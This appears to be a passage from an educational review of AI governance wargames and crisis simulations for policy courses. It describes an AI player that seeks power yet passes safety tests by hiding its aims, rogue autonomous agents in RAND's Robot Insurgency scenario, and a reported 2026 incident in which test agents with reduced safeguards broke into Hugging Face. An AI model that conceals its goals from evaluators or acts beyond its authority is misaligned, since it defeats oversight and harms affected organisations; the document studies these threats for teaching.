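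Adler credits the role with giving him a new way of thinking about the problem, by showing him what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI. He already thought that nobody could reliably control such systems, and the project thanks him for comments on a draft of *AI 2027*. It is much less clear whether the exercise would persuade a student who finds the subject far-fetched, and Adler's essay is not evidence on that.

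He also acknowledges a weakness of the role, since he expects that a real superintelligence would make better plans than his. The facilitator can compensate by letting the AI's moves succeed more easily as the rounds go by, but this can make the AI too powerful. A participant in a later session found that the AI could get its way simply by being persuasive, since by then every important character had an AI adviser. The participant doubted that real systems would be so convincing. Nobody knows which error is larger, so a class should treat what the AI achieves as the facilitator's guess about how powerful it would be.

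The role does teach something that the payoff tables for two states leave out. In that later session, the American laboratories tested their AI for flagrant misbehaviour. The AI wanted power but passed, because it had some scruples and never did anything flagrant. Counting chips in a data centre would not have revealed what it wanted either, though students who have spent an afternoon drafting inspection clauses tend to assume that an honest inspector with full access will find the problem.

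An instructor can also use the dice to bring out disagreement by letting students set the assumed odds that the AI turns out misaligned. Each student writes down a probability before the session. The instructor averages the answers and decides which numbers on a ten-sided die will mean the AI is misaligned, and the AI player rolls the die in private. If the class average is 30%, a 1, 2 or 3 means the AI is misaligned. Afterwards, students can compare how they treated the AI with the probability they wrote down.

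Some readers of these accounts dispute the simplification of having one player represent all the world's AI. One argued that millions of copies running under different instructions would have millions of different goals, which one player, or a handful, cannot represent. Someone who had taken part in a game replied that computing power is very unevenly distributed. In that game, the five largest groups of AIs held about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people, so one to four AI factions was a fair approximation. This answer is reasonable if a few companies keep their best models to themselves, but weaker if many people can run models that are nearly as good.

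### Who has played it

The AI Futures Project reports over 30 sessions of the exercise. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists. The project names no university, and there seems to be no published account of a course that has used the exercise. It would suit a degree programme in public policy well, since it takes little preparation and a session needs one facilitator, a table and some dice.

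The rules are hard to get. Lecturers cannot simply download a facilitator's guide, and anyone who wants to run the exercise, or have the project run it, has to fill in a form. When the project advertised for a developer in 2025, one interested reader asked whether there was a write-up of the exercise, because the website contained "precious little mechanical information". Local groups such as the one in Montréal do run it, so the project evidently shares its materials or at least does not object. The easiest alternative is an adaptation made for the animal movement, because its organisers published the materials for anyone to use.

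### One cautious government

Two variants of the exercise are especially relevant to a course on international agreements because each gives one government unusual foresight, while everyone else acts as the players expect they would. In the first, a competent US administration that is very worried about AI leads an international effort to pause development for as long as possible. In the second, "Optimal China", the Chinese government is the competent and worried one, and it considers American dominance no more acceptable than a catastrophe.

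Someone who played both games reported that humanity won the first easily and the AIs won the second easily. Bargaining power explains the difference. Without a deal, the United States probably wins the race, at some risk of losing control. China therefore gains from nearly any agreement that gives it a share of the future, so it is willing to consider an American proposal for a pause. China has nothing comparable to offer an American government that is ahead and unconcerned about the risk. In the second game, Brazil, an economic partner of China, would not back the Chinese proposal because it was afraid to oppose Washington. China was ahead on safety and put everything it had into closing the gap in computing power, but it still could not improve its position.

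The evidence is a single session of each version, and the player said little about how the first one went. Kokotajlo thought that the Chinese team could have played more boldly and sought a deal earlier, though with only nine months it had few chances. Still, the two games show a difference that a symmetrical payoff table hides. In a stag hunt, either side can start cooperation by reassuring the other, but in these sessions the side with less computing power could not, however sincere it was. A class that plays both versions can ask what China would need to have for its offer to count.

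In the second game, non-nuclear missile strikes also destroyed many data centres, which unexpectedly made Taiwan's chip production more important. For illustration, if the world had chips worth 20 months of Taiwanese production, one more month would add 5%. If strikes destroyed three quarters of that stock, the same month's production would add 20%. An agreement that limits existing data centres would need to cover the chip factories too, or the balance could change within a few months of a war.

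### Nineteen leaders of the animal movement

In September 2025, Sentient Futures, an organisation concerned with the welfare of all sentient beings, ran a version of the exercise in Warsaw for 19 leaders of the animal movement. Its staff had already run the original unchanged to learn how it worked, then tried a new scenario at another event. The Warsaw game had four rounds and took three hours. Its scenario began in January 2029, with China exporting an AI-run system for raising caged chickens to parts of Africa. The roles included meat companies, makers of alternative proteins, campaigners and their funders.

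The format adapted easily to animal advocacy. Players found, for instance, that a strike by vegan staff at an AI company worked only until the company had AGI and could replace them, and that mass campaigns in Africa hardly affected demand for cheap chicken. One participant said that the animal groups had arrived without a strategy worth testing.

A brief pause agreement collapsed, China stockpiled food, and the final round pointed towards a third world war. The earlier game about animals had also ended with the United States and China escalating while everyone forgot about animals. The organisers treat the similar endings as a finding about the pressures their movement will face. The design could equally explain them, because it includes an accelerating technology and two rival powers whatever the topic. The organisers partly concede this, saying that next time they would require more of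 the players' actions to concern animals and fewer to concern the AI race. Teachers who use the format for another topic, such as AI in health care, can expect the game to drift towards the AI race too.

### A language model as game master

With 8 to 14 players and a trained facilitator at each table, 30 sessions reach a few hundred people. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the project said it wanted millions to play through the arrival of superintelligence. Language models would play the other characters, so nobody would have to facilitate. The team was looking for a developer who also understood game design, and it expected the online game to look and feel very different from the tabletop exercise but convey similar content. More than a year later, there is no sign that the game has been released. Other people have built smaller projects, including a free exercise for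 one player. Its makers present it in *Rehearsing the Future* as a way to bring a tool of militaries and policy elites into classrooms and non-profits.

In the most fully described game of this kind, an AI model replaces the referee. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, built it for five teams in the world of *AI 2027*: the US government, China, OpenBrain, a second laboratory that puts safety first, and a coalition of Europe and its allies. Each round, every team submits one to three actions in ordinary language. The model processes all the actions together, generates an account of what happens, sends each team a private report on how it fared, and adjusts four hidden scores per team, each between 0 and 100. The team with the highest combined score wins. Each team also has a secret aim, which the game reveals at the end along with the scores.

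An AI model takes over the hardest part of the facilitator's job, resolving a dozen secret moves in a few minutes without forgetting one. Six umpires shared that work in the Amsterdam megagame. Using the model, a lecturer could run several tables at once for a class of 60. The fixed phases take six and a half minutes a round, or 39 minutes over six rounds, plus the time the model needs. That fits a seminar, but two minutes of private bargaining is too short to draft an agreement, so students would learn more about bluffing than about treaties.

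The rules are inconsistent about how much time the game covers. They set six rounds of about six months each, which makes three years, but give the game's dates as mid-2026 to mid-2028. The difference matters because it changes how long players have to prevent a disaster, and a human facilitator would have to explain it if a player noticed.

According to the game's website, "There are no dice. No luck", and outcomes depend on the quality of each team's strategy. Students should question this claim most, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same moves might produce a different history on a second run. A player who rolls dice knows that the plan had, say, a one-in-three chance and can object that the odds were too low, but a player reading a model's confident story has no odds to dispute. The model also judges the quality of each strategy, and it may well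 reward a fluently written order over a shrewd one.

A second problem, specific to this subject, is that the model's training data very probably included *AI 2027* and the arguments about it, and the rules also give it the scenario's outline. When it judges what would plausibly happen next, it may choose the scenario's next event. A human referee who has read the scenario has the same bias, but players can ask a person to explain a ruling. The company that made the model may also be one of the characters, and the same conflict of interest arises when a model plays a delegation in a treaty exercise.

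Unlike a human, a model can judge the same round afresh many times. An instructor could save the teams' orders from the decisive round, submit them ten times and show the class how many times the pause held. If it held in nine runs, the teams' choices probably made that outcome likely, at least in the model's judgment, but if it held in only five, the outcome the class saw was close to a coin toss.

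Military users are still checking whether models can do such work. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the centre's first AI-enabled wargame, held in November 2025 to see how well people and models work together in every function of a game at once. Wolfe's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) examines the narrower question of whether a model can be a realistic opponent in an Arctic crisis, and notes that this had received little attention compared with AI as an adviser. In Wargaming Weekly's *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?*, a hobbyist describes going through the same zombie-outbreak scenario twice, first with a novelist helping to judge it and then with an AI as judge. He already knew the scenario the second time, so his experience is a poor comparison of the two, but a lecturer could make a better one by giving two groups the same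 opening and different referees.

If the other players are models too, the exercise also loses the experience of playing face to face with people. Adler's account depends on who was in the room, and the makers of Intelligence Rising prefer to run their game in person even though its online version has human players. A student alone with a screen can learn the sequence of events, but it is harder to see how they would learn what it feels like when a friend across the table breaks a promise.

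### Whose forecast it is

A player who spends four hours in the world of *AI 2027* may come to treat it as the future. The format encourages this. The Montréal organisers recommend the scenario as preparation, tell players that the aim is realism and ask them to build "the most plausible branch of the future". Players are also unlikely to know that more than a dozen early sessions of the exercise, with hundreds of participants, informed the writing of *AI 2027*. Because later players start from a scenario that earlier games helped shape, a game that resembles it is only weak evidence for it.

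The designers' view of the danger also differs from the average expert's. Team members put the chance that misaligned AI leads to human extinction at 10% to 30%. Qubit notes that this estimate is not extreme among AI safety researchers, but that scientists as a whole are far from agreeing on it.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that the measurable ones were coming true at about 65% of the forecast pace, while most of the qualitative ones were on schedule. The exercise's opening position is set 24 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. At 65% of the forecast pace, that position would arrive after 37 months, around May 2028. The Montréal session already uses a later starting date, January 2028.

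The project's next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, proposes avoiding catastrophe through an agreement between the United States and China in 2029. In the scenario without one, companies fully automate AI research around 2030 and superintelligence could follow the same year, according to ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*, a Japanese summary. The original story had superintelligence at the end of 2027.

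Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario and so is not a neutral judge, claims in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that it correctly predicted how quickly coding agents took over in early 2026. His claim is compatible with the grading, since a forecast can be right about what will happen but place it too early.

However, the grading covers only the approach to automated research, while students play the nine months after it, when AI is supposed to speed up its own improvement. The forecasters regard that period as much less predictable, which is why they start the game there. Progress in 2025 was slower than forecast, but that does not prove whether the later acceleration would be fast or slow.

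MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) expects events to move slightly more slowly than the scenario does, because developers will hit bottlenecks sooner and have more trouble overcoming them. But it also expects fiercer competition, worse security and more rogue agents, so the world it describes is no safer. It also objects to combining every American company into OpenBrain, because the real companies differ so much. The exercise makes the same simplification, but a class with enough people could add a second American laboratory, as Contrary Research did.

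Instructors who want a scenario that disagrees about the speed of AI progress have to look elsewhere. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes a scenario called "Plateau", in which AI reaches technical limits and settles into useful but narrow applications. Its predictions have proved at least as inaccurate as those in *AI 2027*, since it depicted models still failing at basic reasoning in 2026 while American investment stalled. AI could still plateau later, and that would make a good second session. The facilitator would use the same opening and roles but stop the AI's improvement after the second turn without telling anyone. Teams that bombed a data centre in the third turn would then have to justify the attack even though the danger never came.

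Students can also try to write a better scenario than *AI 2027*. When it came out, the project offered $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. A class that has just played the exercise is well prepared to write an alternative, and the instructor can use the best one as the next year's opening position.

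## RAND's Day After AGI exercises, one government in one crisis

The 10 to 16 players in a Day After AGI exercise all represent the US government. They act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where the heads of the main departments and agencies agree on advice for the president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the committee. The group has two hours to recommend a response to a sudden development in AI. RAND's designers choose developments that are an acute crisis for American security or the economy and also a sign of a much larger change, so the committee needs to address both.

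Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue in *Infinite Potential* that Washington is unlikely to have policies ready for AGI, because experts disagree about what would count as AGI, let alone what it would do to a country. They think Washington will more probably make policy one crisis at a time, and that officials can at least prepare for the crises. RAND therefore runs the exercises to collect the questions players ask, the capabilities they wish the government had and the plans, or "playbooks", they wish somebody had written. The players are mainly a source of information for researchers, though RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now presents the exercises as preparation for the players too.

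### How a session runs

The exercise has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the committee using intelligence reports and public information, and the players question the expert. The facilitator then leads a discussion of what the government should aim for, what it could do and what might follow. In the second turn, the expert returns with new information, usually bad news. At the end, the players review their first recommendations in light of what they have learned. Some groups also "backcast", working out what the government could have done earlier to prevent or soften the crisis.

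RAND sets the crisis 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that politics, technology and the country's weak points are otherwise much the same as today. Players don't have to learn an invented world or prepare beforehand. They represent the interests of their assigned post, but they can depart from those interests and need not imitate whoever holds the post now. This avoids the difficulty that Intelligence Rising players had in portraying particular presidents.

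By the time RAND published its first results in October 2025, it had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play, according to Rich Girven of RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. If each session lasted two hours, the average was about 13 to 14 players. RAND now reports hundreds of simulations.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots that produced the first results. Intelligence agencies tell the committee that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company tells the government that one of its systems has crossed a performance threshold, claims that this is AGI and asks for direct government support.

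Players first had to judge whether either claim was true. The 12-month deadline implied a claim about how close the technology was, and the company's request included an explicit technical claim. The committee could not check either one, and both claimants stood to gain from sounding confident. Girven lists credible technical verification among the needs that came up across the runs. Verification usually means checking on a foreign rival, but here the government also needed to check on a domestic company.

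Players then discussed what would go wrong if China built AGI first. They debated whether the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage or a brief one, and wanted the government to be able to assess this quickly. Some options would help American developers but might make a crisis between the two countries more likely or harder to control. Players who expected a lasting advantage took these options more seriously.

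To speed up American work, players often proposed capital investment and looser energy regulation. They also identified ways to give laboratories access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. Players on the same committee disagreed about China. Those who thought falling behind China was a greater danger than any threat to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or accelerate America's. Others put the safety risks first and were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Roussel and colleagues produced the same split in a payoff model by varying how much harm a government expects from losing control.

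Players also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently. Some definitions require only that a machine match people, while others stress that it would quickly go far beyond them. People who use the second kind have more reason to fear a decisive lead, and the players who expected such a lead wanted an aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. A teacher could ask each student to write down a definition before the second briefing and compare it with the student's advice afterwards, which would probably show that some disagreements about China come from different definitions of AGI.

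Before using the scenario in class, an instructor should reconsider the sum of $200 billion, which no longer sounds like a moonshot. The background notes to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Regulating AI*, a short classroom simulation, mention technology companies committing hundreds of billions of dollars to AI. The instructor should also decide whether news of the programme comes from American intelligence, as in Predd and colleagues' version, or from a Chinese announcement, as Girven writes. Intelligence about a secret plan makes students ask how good the source is, whereas a public announcement should make them ask why Beijing wants Washington to know.

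### An attack without a culprit

Smith and colleagues' report, RR-A4231-1, covers four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The scenario opens with a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the committee learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

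All four groups spent much of the first turn on who was behind the attack, because the most effective responses to the different suspects were incompatible. If China was responsible, players regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players might want a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they would need to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks.

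A small example with invented points shows why attribution mattered so much. Suppose there are only two suspects, and let p be the chance that China did it.

| | China did it | A rogue AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | +4 | −8 |
| Work with China | −4 | +4 |
| Harden networks and wait | 0 | 0 |

Mobilising scores 12p − 8 on average, working with China scores 4 − 8p, and waiting scores 0. Mobilising is therefore better than waiting only if p is above two thirds, and cooperation is better than waiting only if p is below one half. Between one half and two thirds, the committee should wait. At 60%, mobilising and cooperation both average −0.8, while a committee that knew the culprit would score 4 whoever it was. Knowing the culprit would therefore gain the committee 4 points over waiting, which is a good reason to ask for better forensic tools before better weapons.

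Waiting corresponds to what the players called "no-regret" options, which make sense whoever is behind the attack. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But waiting does harm if another attack is coming. In the example, once that harm is more than 0.8 points, waiting is never the best choice, and a committee at 60% has to gamble. The players similarly said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses.

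Players also wanted to unplug vulnerable infrastructure but did not know which systems were most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They were unsure whether the government could shut down specific machines. In the second turn they wanted to attack the AI agents and considered options ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. The two groups that discussed messages to the public could not agree on the role of civilians. Some players thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed.

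### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack killed nobody and was much smaller than RAND's scenario, but the culprit was also unknown at first. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, as summarised in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

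| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 | Detects an intrusion and stops it | Does not know that its agents are responsible |
| 16 | Discloses an attack by an AI agent, owner unknown | Still does not know |
| 17 | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 | Does not know who attacked it | Receives an alert about unusual account activity |
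| 20 | No public attribution yet | Finds evidence that its own agents did it |
| 21 | Knows who attacked it | Accepts responsibility in public |

How long attribution took depends on which start date is used. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, first said the hack began on 11 July, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. The company's later analysis moved the start back to 9 July, as the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) reported, and OpenAI's report dates the start of the main attack to 8 July. OpenAI therefore identified its agent as responsible nine to twelve days after the attack started, seven days after it ended and four days after the public heard of it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that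 OpenAI confirmed its role to Hugging Face roughly ten days after the intrusion. RAND's interval of one week was a fair guess, if slightly optimistic.

People learned the facts in a different order, though. RAND's committee first learns of an attack and only later that AI agents were behind it, whereas Hugging Face knew early that agents were responsible. On 16 July, the company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous agent system had run the intrusion from end to end. It did not know which model powered the agents, and suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone could download. Both suggestions were wrong. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, running in an internal test with reduced safeguards.

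Knowing that an AI had carried out the attack did not establish whose AI it was or whether anyone had intended the attack. RAND's players had asked for the means to answer both questions. Hugging Face's chief executive said on 21 July that he strongly believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

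The evidence came from inside OpenAI, and the published accounts do not credit any government agency with solving the case. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, and according to Fox Business it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised what had happened. RAND's players had expected the government to depend on network owners for information, and thought it might need partnerships with AI laboratories because most of the expertise was there.

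OpenAI's message of 17 July is the most useful detail for a game designer. Four days after the attack ended, the company responsible wrote to the victim as a possible fellow victim. In most exercises, a player who runs a laboratory and denies an attack is either innocent or lying. The July case adds a third possibility, an executive who denies the attack in good faith and is wrong. A committee that accepts the denial will stop suspecting the laboratory and look harder at China.

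Officials outside the two companies learned about the episode gradually. On 23 July a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's chief technology adviser, had been briefed (Reuters, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026). A day later neither company had given the exact date of the attack (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). On 31 July the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) were still asking OpenAI for a briefing. OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, 37 days after it had identified its own agents. Reporting such an incident was not mandatory. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that the episode shows the need for better rules on sharing information. It would be sensible for a student committee to debate that proposal after the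 second turn.

### Who played, and what the notes can show

The four Robot Insurgency sessions ran over two months from spring 2025 and filled 50 seats. Current or former government officials took 17 of them, senior analysts 18 and junior analysts 15. RAND invited officials from the departments of War, State, the Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies, and looked for people who knew AI policy as well as people whose agencies it might affect. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later set of ten sessions with 119 participants. In that scenario, a virus designed by AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Players ranked better biological surveillance and early warning as the most important need.

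The mix of players varied a great deal between sessions. All 11 players in the fourth Robot Insurgency session were current or former officials, while nine of the 12 in the third were junior analysts. The third group was the closest to a class of graduate students, but Smith and colleagues pool the results, so teachers cannot tell whether the junior analysts gave different advice.

A notetaker at each session recorded the discussion, noting the judgments that decisions depended on and the capabilities and playbooks that players requested or implied. RAND analysts who had watched the sessions then reviewed the notes and compared them across sessions. Smith and colleagues state whether a point came up in all four sessions or in two, but not how many players supported it. They do not mention a vote, a questionnaire or an independent second reading of the notes.

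If the notetaker is listening for capabilities and playbooks, every session will almost certainly produce a list of things for the government to build. Those categories also make it hard to record a committee's view that the government should do less. RAND adjusted the scenario slightly between sessions. The work was partly funded by gifts from donors including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have long supported work on AI risk, though RAND states that donors have no influence on its findings. The reports are good evidence of what informed people ask for when an expert confronts them with such a crisis, but much weaker evidence that these are the right things to build. RAND did not set out to measure what the players learned.

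### What a single committee teaches, and what it cannot

Two hours is little time for 14 people. If the two briefings take ten minutes each and the closing discussion takes 20, each player has less than six minutes to speak, even if the facilitator says nothing. Students have to state a view in a few sentences, defend it against someone with a different brief, and accept that the National Security Advisor will pass on a summary. Teams in Intelligence Rising are also short of time, but they spend much of it bargaining with other teams, while players in the RAND exercise argue only within one government.

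That argument is the format's main advantage over a game with several teams, where the two or three people playing the United States want the same thing and soon agree. A committee of ten or more has to work out a shared position. During a cyberattack, a defence secretary worried about Taiwan and a treasury secretary worried about the cost of shutting down the economy can both be right, and the president still needs one recommendation. RAND's light role-play may weaken this disagreement, since players can abandon their department's position whenever they like. Students have no career in the department to draw on, so an instructor should write a half-page brief for each post, with one thing it must protect and one fact that nobody else has.

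The exercise is also good at teaching people to give advice without knowing the facts. In Robot Insurgency, a committee that prepared to confront China learns a week later that it needed China's help. The reversal doesn't come from dice or a facilitator's ruling, so players can review what they knew in the first turn and ask whether they should have kept more options open.

A single committee cannot teach reciprocity, because RAND writes both turns in advance and China does not respond to anything the committee recommends. Players in Two Moonshots who favour an understanding with Beijing never find out whether it would have accepted, demanded more, or signed and cheated. Those who favour racing do not face the consequences either. In all four Robot Insurgency sessions, players said that a back channel to China on rogue AI would be helpful. But no one was playing China, so students could not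 learn how trust grows or fails to grow.

The script also makes the designers' view of China a fact of the game, much as the rules of Intelligence Rising do with American politics. In Intelligence Rising, though, the people playing China can surprise everyone.

An instructor with a second room and a second facilitator can fix much of this. Half the class acts as the American committee, and the other half advises the Chinese leadership. After the first turn, each group writes a one-paragraph decision, which the facilitators add to the other group's second briefing. Two Moonshots suits this format well. The Chinese group hears that an American company may be close to AGI and decides whether to launch the programme, so the American group faces a rival whose choice depends partly on what the Americans decide. The facilitators need perhaps 15 minutes to rewrite the briefings, which they could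 do in a break between two classes.

### Crisis exercises in universities

RAND allows noncommercial use of its reports but requires permission for commercial reuse, so teachers of an ordinary degree course can probably borrow from them freely, while organizers of a paid course for executives should ask first. Smith and colleagues print an outline of the scenario, the decisions for each turn and the issues that players raised, but not the expert's briefing or the courses of action that staff present to the committee. A teacher would therefore have to write a page or two of mock intelligence for each turn. RAND says it has run simulations for academics, but no university seems to have described using one in a course.

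The Council on Foreign Relations' simulation is easier to adopt because it was written for high schools and universities. Students sit as the National Security Council and choose between seeking an international regime for AI, regulating it at federal level and limiting regulation. The notes explain the trade-offs clearly, but no new events occur during the exercise. It would work well as a first class. The instructor could then deliver the second briefing from Two Moonshots and ask whether anyone wants to change their vote.

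Georgia Tech's *Faculty, Students Pilot AI Crisis Simulation* describes a half-day pilot in April 2025 that students designed and faculty played. The university's AI Safety Initiative built it with the Model UN group. Players represented governments, companies and other organisations, and followed the crisis through a stream of invented press releases and intelligence reports. When a World Health Organization report revealed AI-enabled pathogens in Central Asia, the player for China closed the borders and brought back pandemic lockdowns, which confused the other players. The simulation's director said he could not have predicted this, so a scripted China would not have done it. Meanwhile, the player for OpenAI used the tension over Taiwan to push for military contracts.

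In the same week, the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran a workshop alongside a symposium of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies in Washington. Participants played American agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments, including China's. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the scenario, in which they received ambiguous intelligence that a laboratory might have lost control of an AI, and then signs of foreign interference and of a Chinese breakthrough. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was no plan or manual for any of this, and that writing a comprehensive enough one seemed impossible. RAND's players also found that the plans were missing, but they were more hopeful that somebody could write them.

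Policy schools already have much of what they need to run a crisis exercise regularly in a course. *From simulation to strategy* (Shahwan Edwards and Shrestha, 2025) describes the tenth annual Cyber 9/12 competition, held with Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, where more than twenty student teams from ten states advised the Principals Committee on a cyber crisis. At the University of Virginia's Batten School, master's students designed the 90-minute exercise in the National Security Policy Center's *NSPC Crisis Simulation* (2026), about evacuating Americans from Bahrain. Neither exercise is about advanced AI, but each would need only a new scenario to cover it. Published AI exercises of this kind from war colleges are harder to find. Courses outside the United States need not simulate the US government. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* draws on a full-day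 exercise that the think tank held with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025.

The July 2026 incident could supply the new scenario with a real sequence of events. The instructor gives the committee Hugging Face's notice of 16 July and asks for a recommendation within half an hour. The committee then learns that several AI companies have asked the victim whether their data is safe. One of those companies is the culprit and does not know it. The instructor reveals that company's admission of 21 July last. The instructor should change the companies' names, because most students will remember how the incident ended.

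## What controlled studies of simulations have found

There appears to be no published controlled study of whether AI governance exercises teach players anything. The evidence on Intelligence Rising is its facilitators' impressions, and the evidence on the Amsterdam megagame is a questionnaire that participants filled in afterwards. Most of the useful evidence comes from climate policy, European politics and introductory international relations.

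The closest experiment on AI tests how people behave in a race, not what they learn from it. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each participant runs a company against one anonymous competitor. In every round, both choose to develop their technology safely or unsafely, and whoever has made the most progress after the last round wins. The game lasts at least five rounds and ten on average, so players don't know which round will be the last, whereas in Intelligence Rising they do. The main result, that falling behind makes people less careful, therefore seems to hold even when players cannot plan for a final round. Researchers could also use the game to test the effect of a governance exercise, by comparing how often students who had and had not taken part chose the unsafe option.

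*Designing Transformational Games to Support Socio-ethical Reasoning about Generative AI* (2026) deals with learning, but its subject is bias in AI-generated images. Sixteen girls aged 13 to 18 played two games during a five-day summer workshop. The workshop taught them about stereotypes and algorithmic bias just before the second game, so their answers afterwards cannot show how much that game contributed.

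Whether a simulation works depends on what a teacher wants from it. Suppose a class has spent two afternoons negotiating an AI treaty. Five different results could count as success, and the evidence for them from other subjects is very uneven:

| Outcome | What would show it after a treaty exercise | Evidence from other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | Students call it engaging | Good |
| Self-reported learning | Students say they now understand verification | Fairly good, but a poor guide to exam results |
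| Tested knowledge | Students can explain in an exam why weak inspections invite cheating | Usually a gain, seldom a clearly larger one than other teaching gives |
| Changed attitudes | Students think a treaty more or less desirable than before | Changes soon after play, mostly without a comparison group |
| Behaviour months later | Students choose a thesis on arms control, or ask about inspections at work | Almost none |

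### Enjoyment and the sense of having learned

The largest study is of *World Climate*, the mock summit in which the C-ROADS computer model calculates the effect of each pledge. In *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018) surveyed people before and after 39 sessions in eight countries. Of those who answered afterwards, 92% found the simulation engaging and 81% said it made them more motivated to address climate change.

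Relying on volunteers is a common weakness of this research, because people who sign up for an exercise usually like it. In this study, 56% of participants had chosen a climate event or course. The other 44% had to take part for a course on something else and gained about as much, which makes the result more convincing.

Missing answers are a bigger worry. Of the 2,042 participants, 62% answered the second survey and only 42% returned a pair of surveys complete enough to use. In the largest session, with 270 people at Harvard Business School, only 31% did. Rooney-Varga and colleagues found similar gains in sessions with high and low response rates. But the people who completed both surveys already knew more about the effects of climate change, and were more inclined to act on it, than those who did not.

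Players' opinions of what they learned are also a poor guide to their exam results. *Outsourcing Learning* (Raymond, 2015) reviews several simulations that Raymond used in his international relations courses at Salve Regina University, including a Middle East crisis exercise in 2006. The players' exam scores in that exercise were not significantly better than those of students who had lectures and ordinary assignments. The players called the exercise useful but rated his teaching lower.

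Six years later he adopted Statecraft, a commercial online game in which teams run invented countries. Students who played it rated the course 13% to 14% higher than an earlier class without a simulation had on whether they had learned a great deal and become more independent thinkers, and 20% to 40% higher on the clarity of his teaching and the usefulness of the materials. Final grades did not differ significantly.

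Ratings fell after one simulation and rose after another, while results hardly changed in either case. Raymond argues that evaluations may be as useful as grades for judging learning, because grade inflation has made grades less informative. That seems to be a reason to write a better test. His comparison is also weak, because only 13 students in the class without a simulation filled in an evaluation, and because he changed one of the books and replaced the midterm exam with quizzes when he introduced Statecraft.

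Like most researchers in this field, Raymond assessed his own course. A teacher who has chosen or designed an exercise will probably run it with more energy than the lecture it replaces, and a colleague who borrows the materials may not get the same result. There is a hint of this in the World Climate data, where project members ran 29 of the 39 sessions. Participants' feelings of hope grew more in those sessions than in the ones run by people who had taught themselves to run it, but gains in knowledge did not depend on who ran the session.

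### Tested knowledge

World Climate participants did know more afterwards. The share who recognised the human cause of climate change rose from 74% to 85%, and the share who understood how carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere rose from 33% to 50%. Even many well-educated adults wrongly think that holding emissions steady would stop the build-up. Half the participants still misunderstood the build-up shortly after a session in which the facilitator demonstrates it with the model.

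Rooney-Varga and colleagues had no control group of similar people who did something else and took the same tests. As they acknowledge, they therefore could not tell what a good lecture would have achieved in the same two or three hours, or whether the first survey prompted people to listen for the answers. The difficulty is greater over a whole term. UConn Today's *It's a World of Possibilities* reports that middle-school pupils' writing scores "in many cases double" after 14 weeks of GlobalEd 2, an online game in which classes represent countries and work on problems such as water supply. But the pupils also have 14 weeks of ordinary lessons, which presumably improve their writing too.

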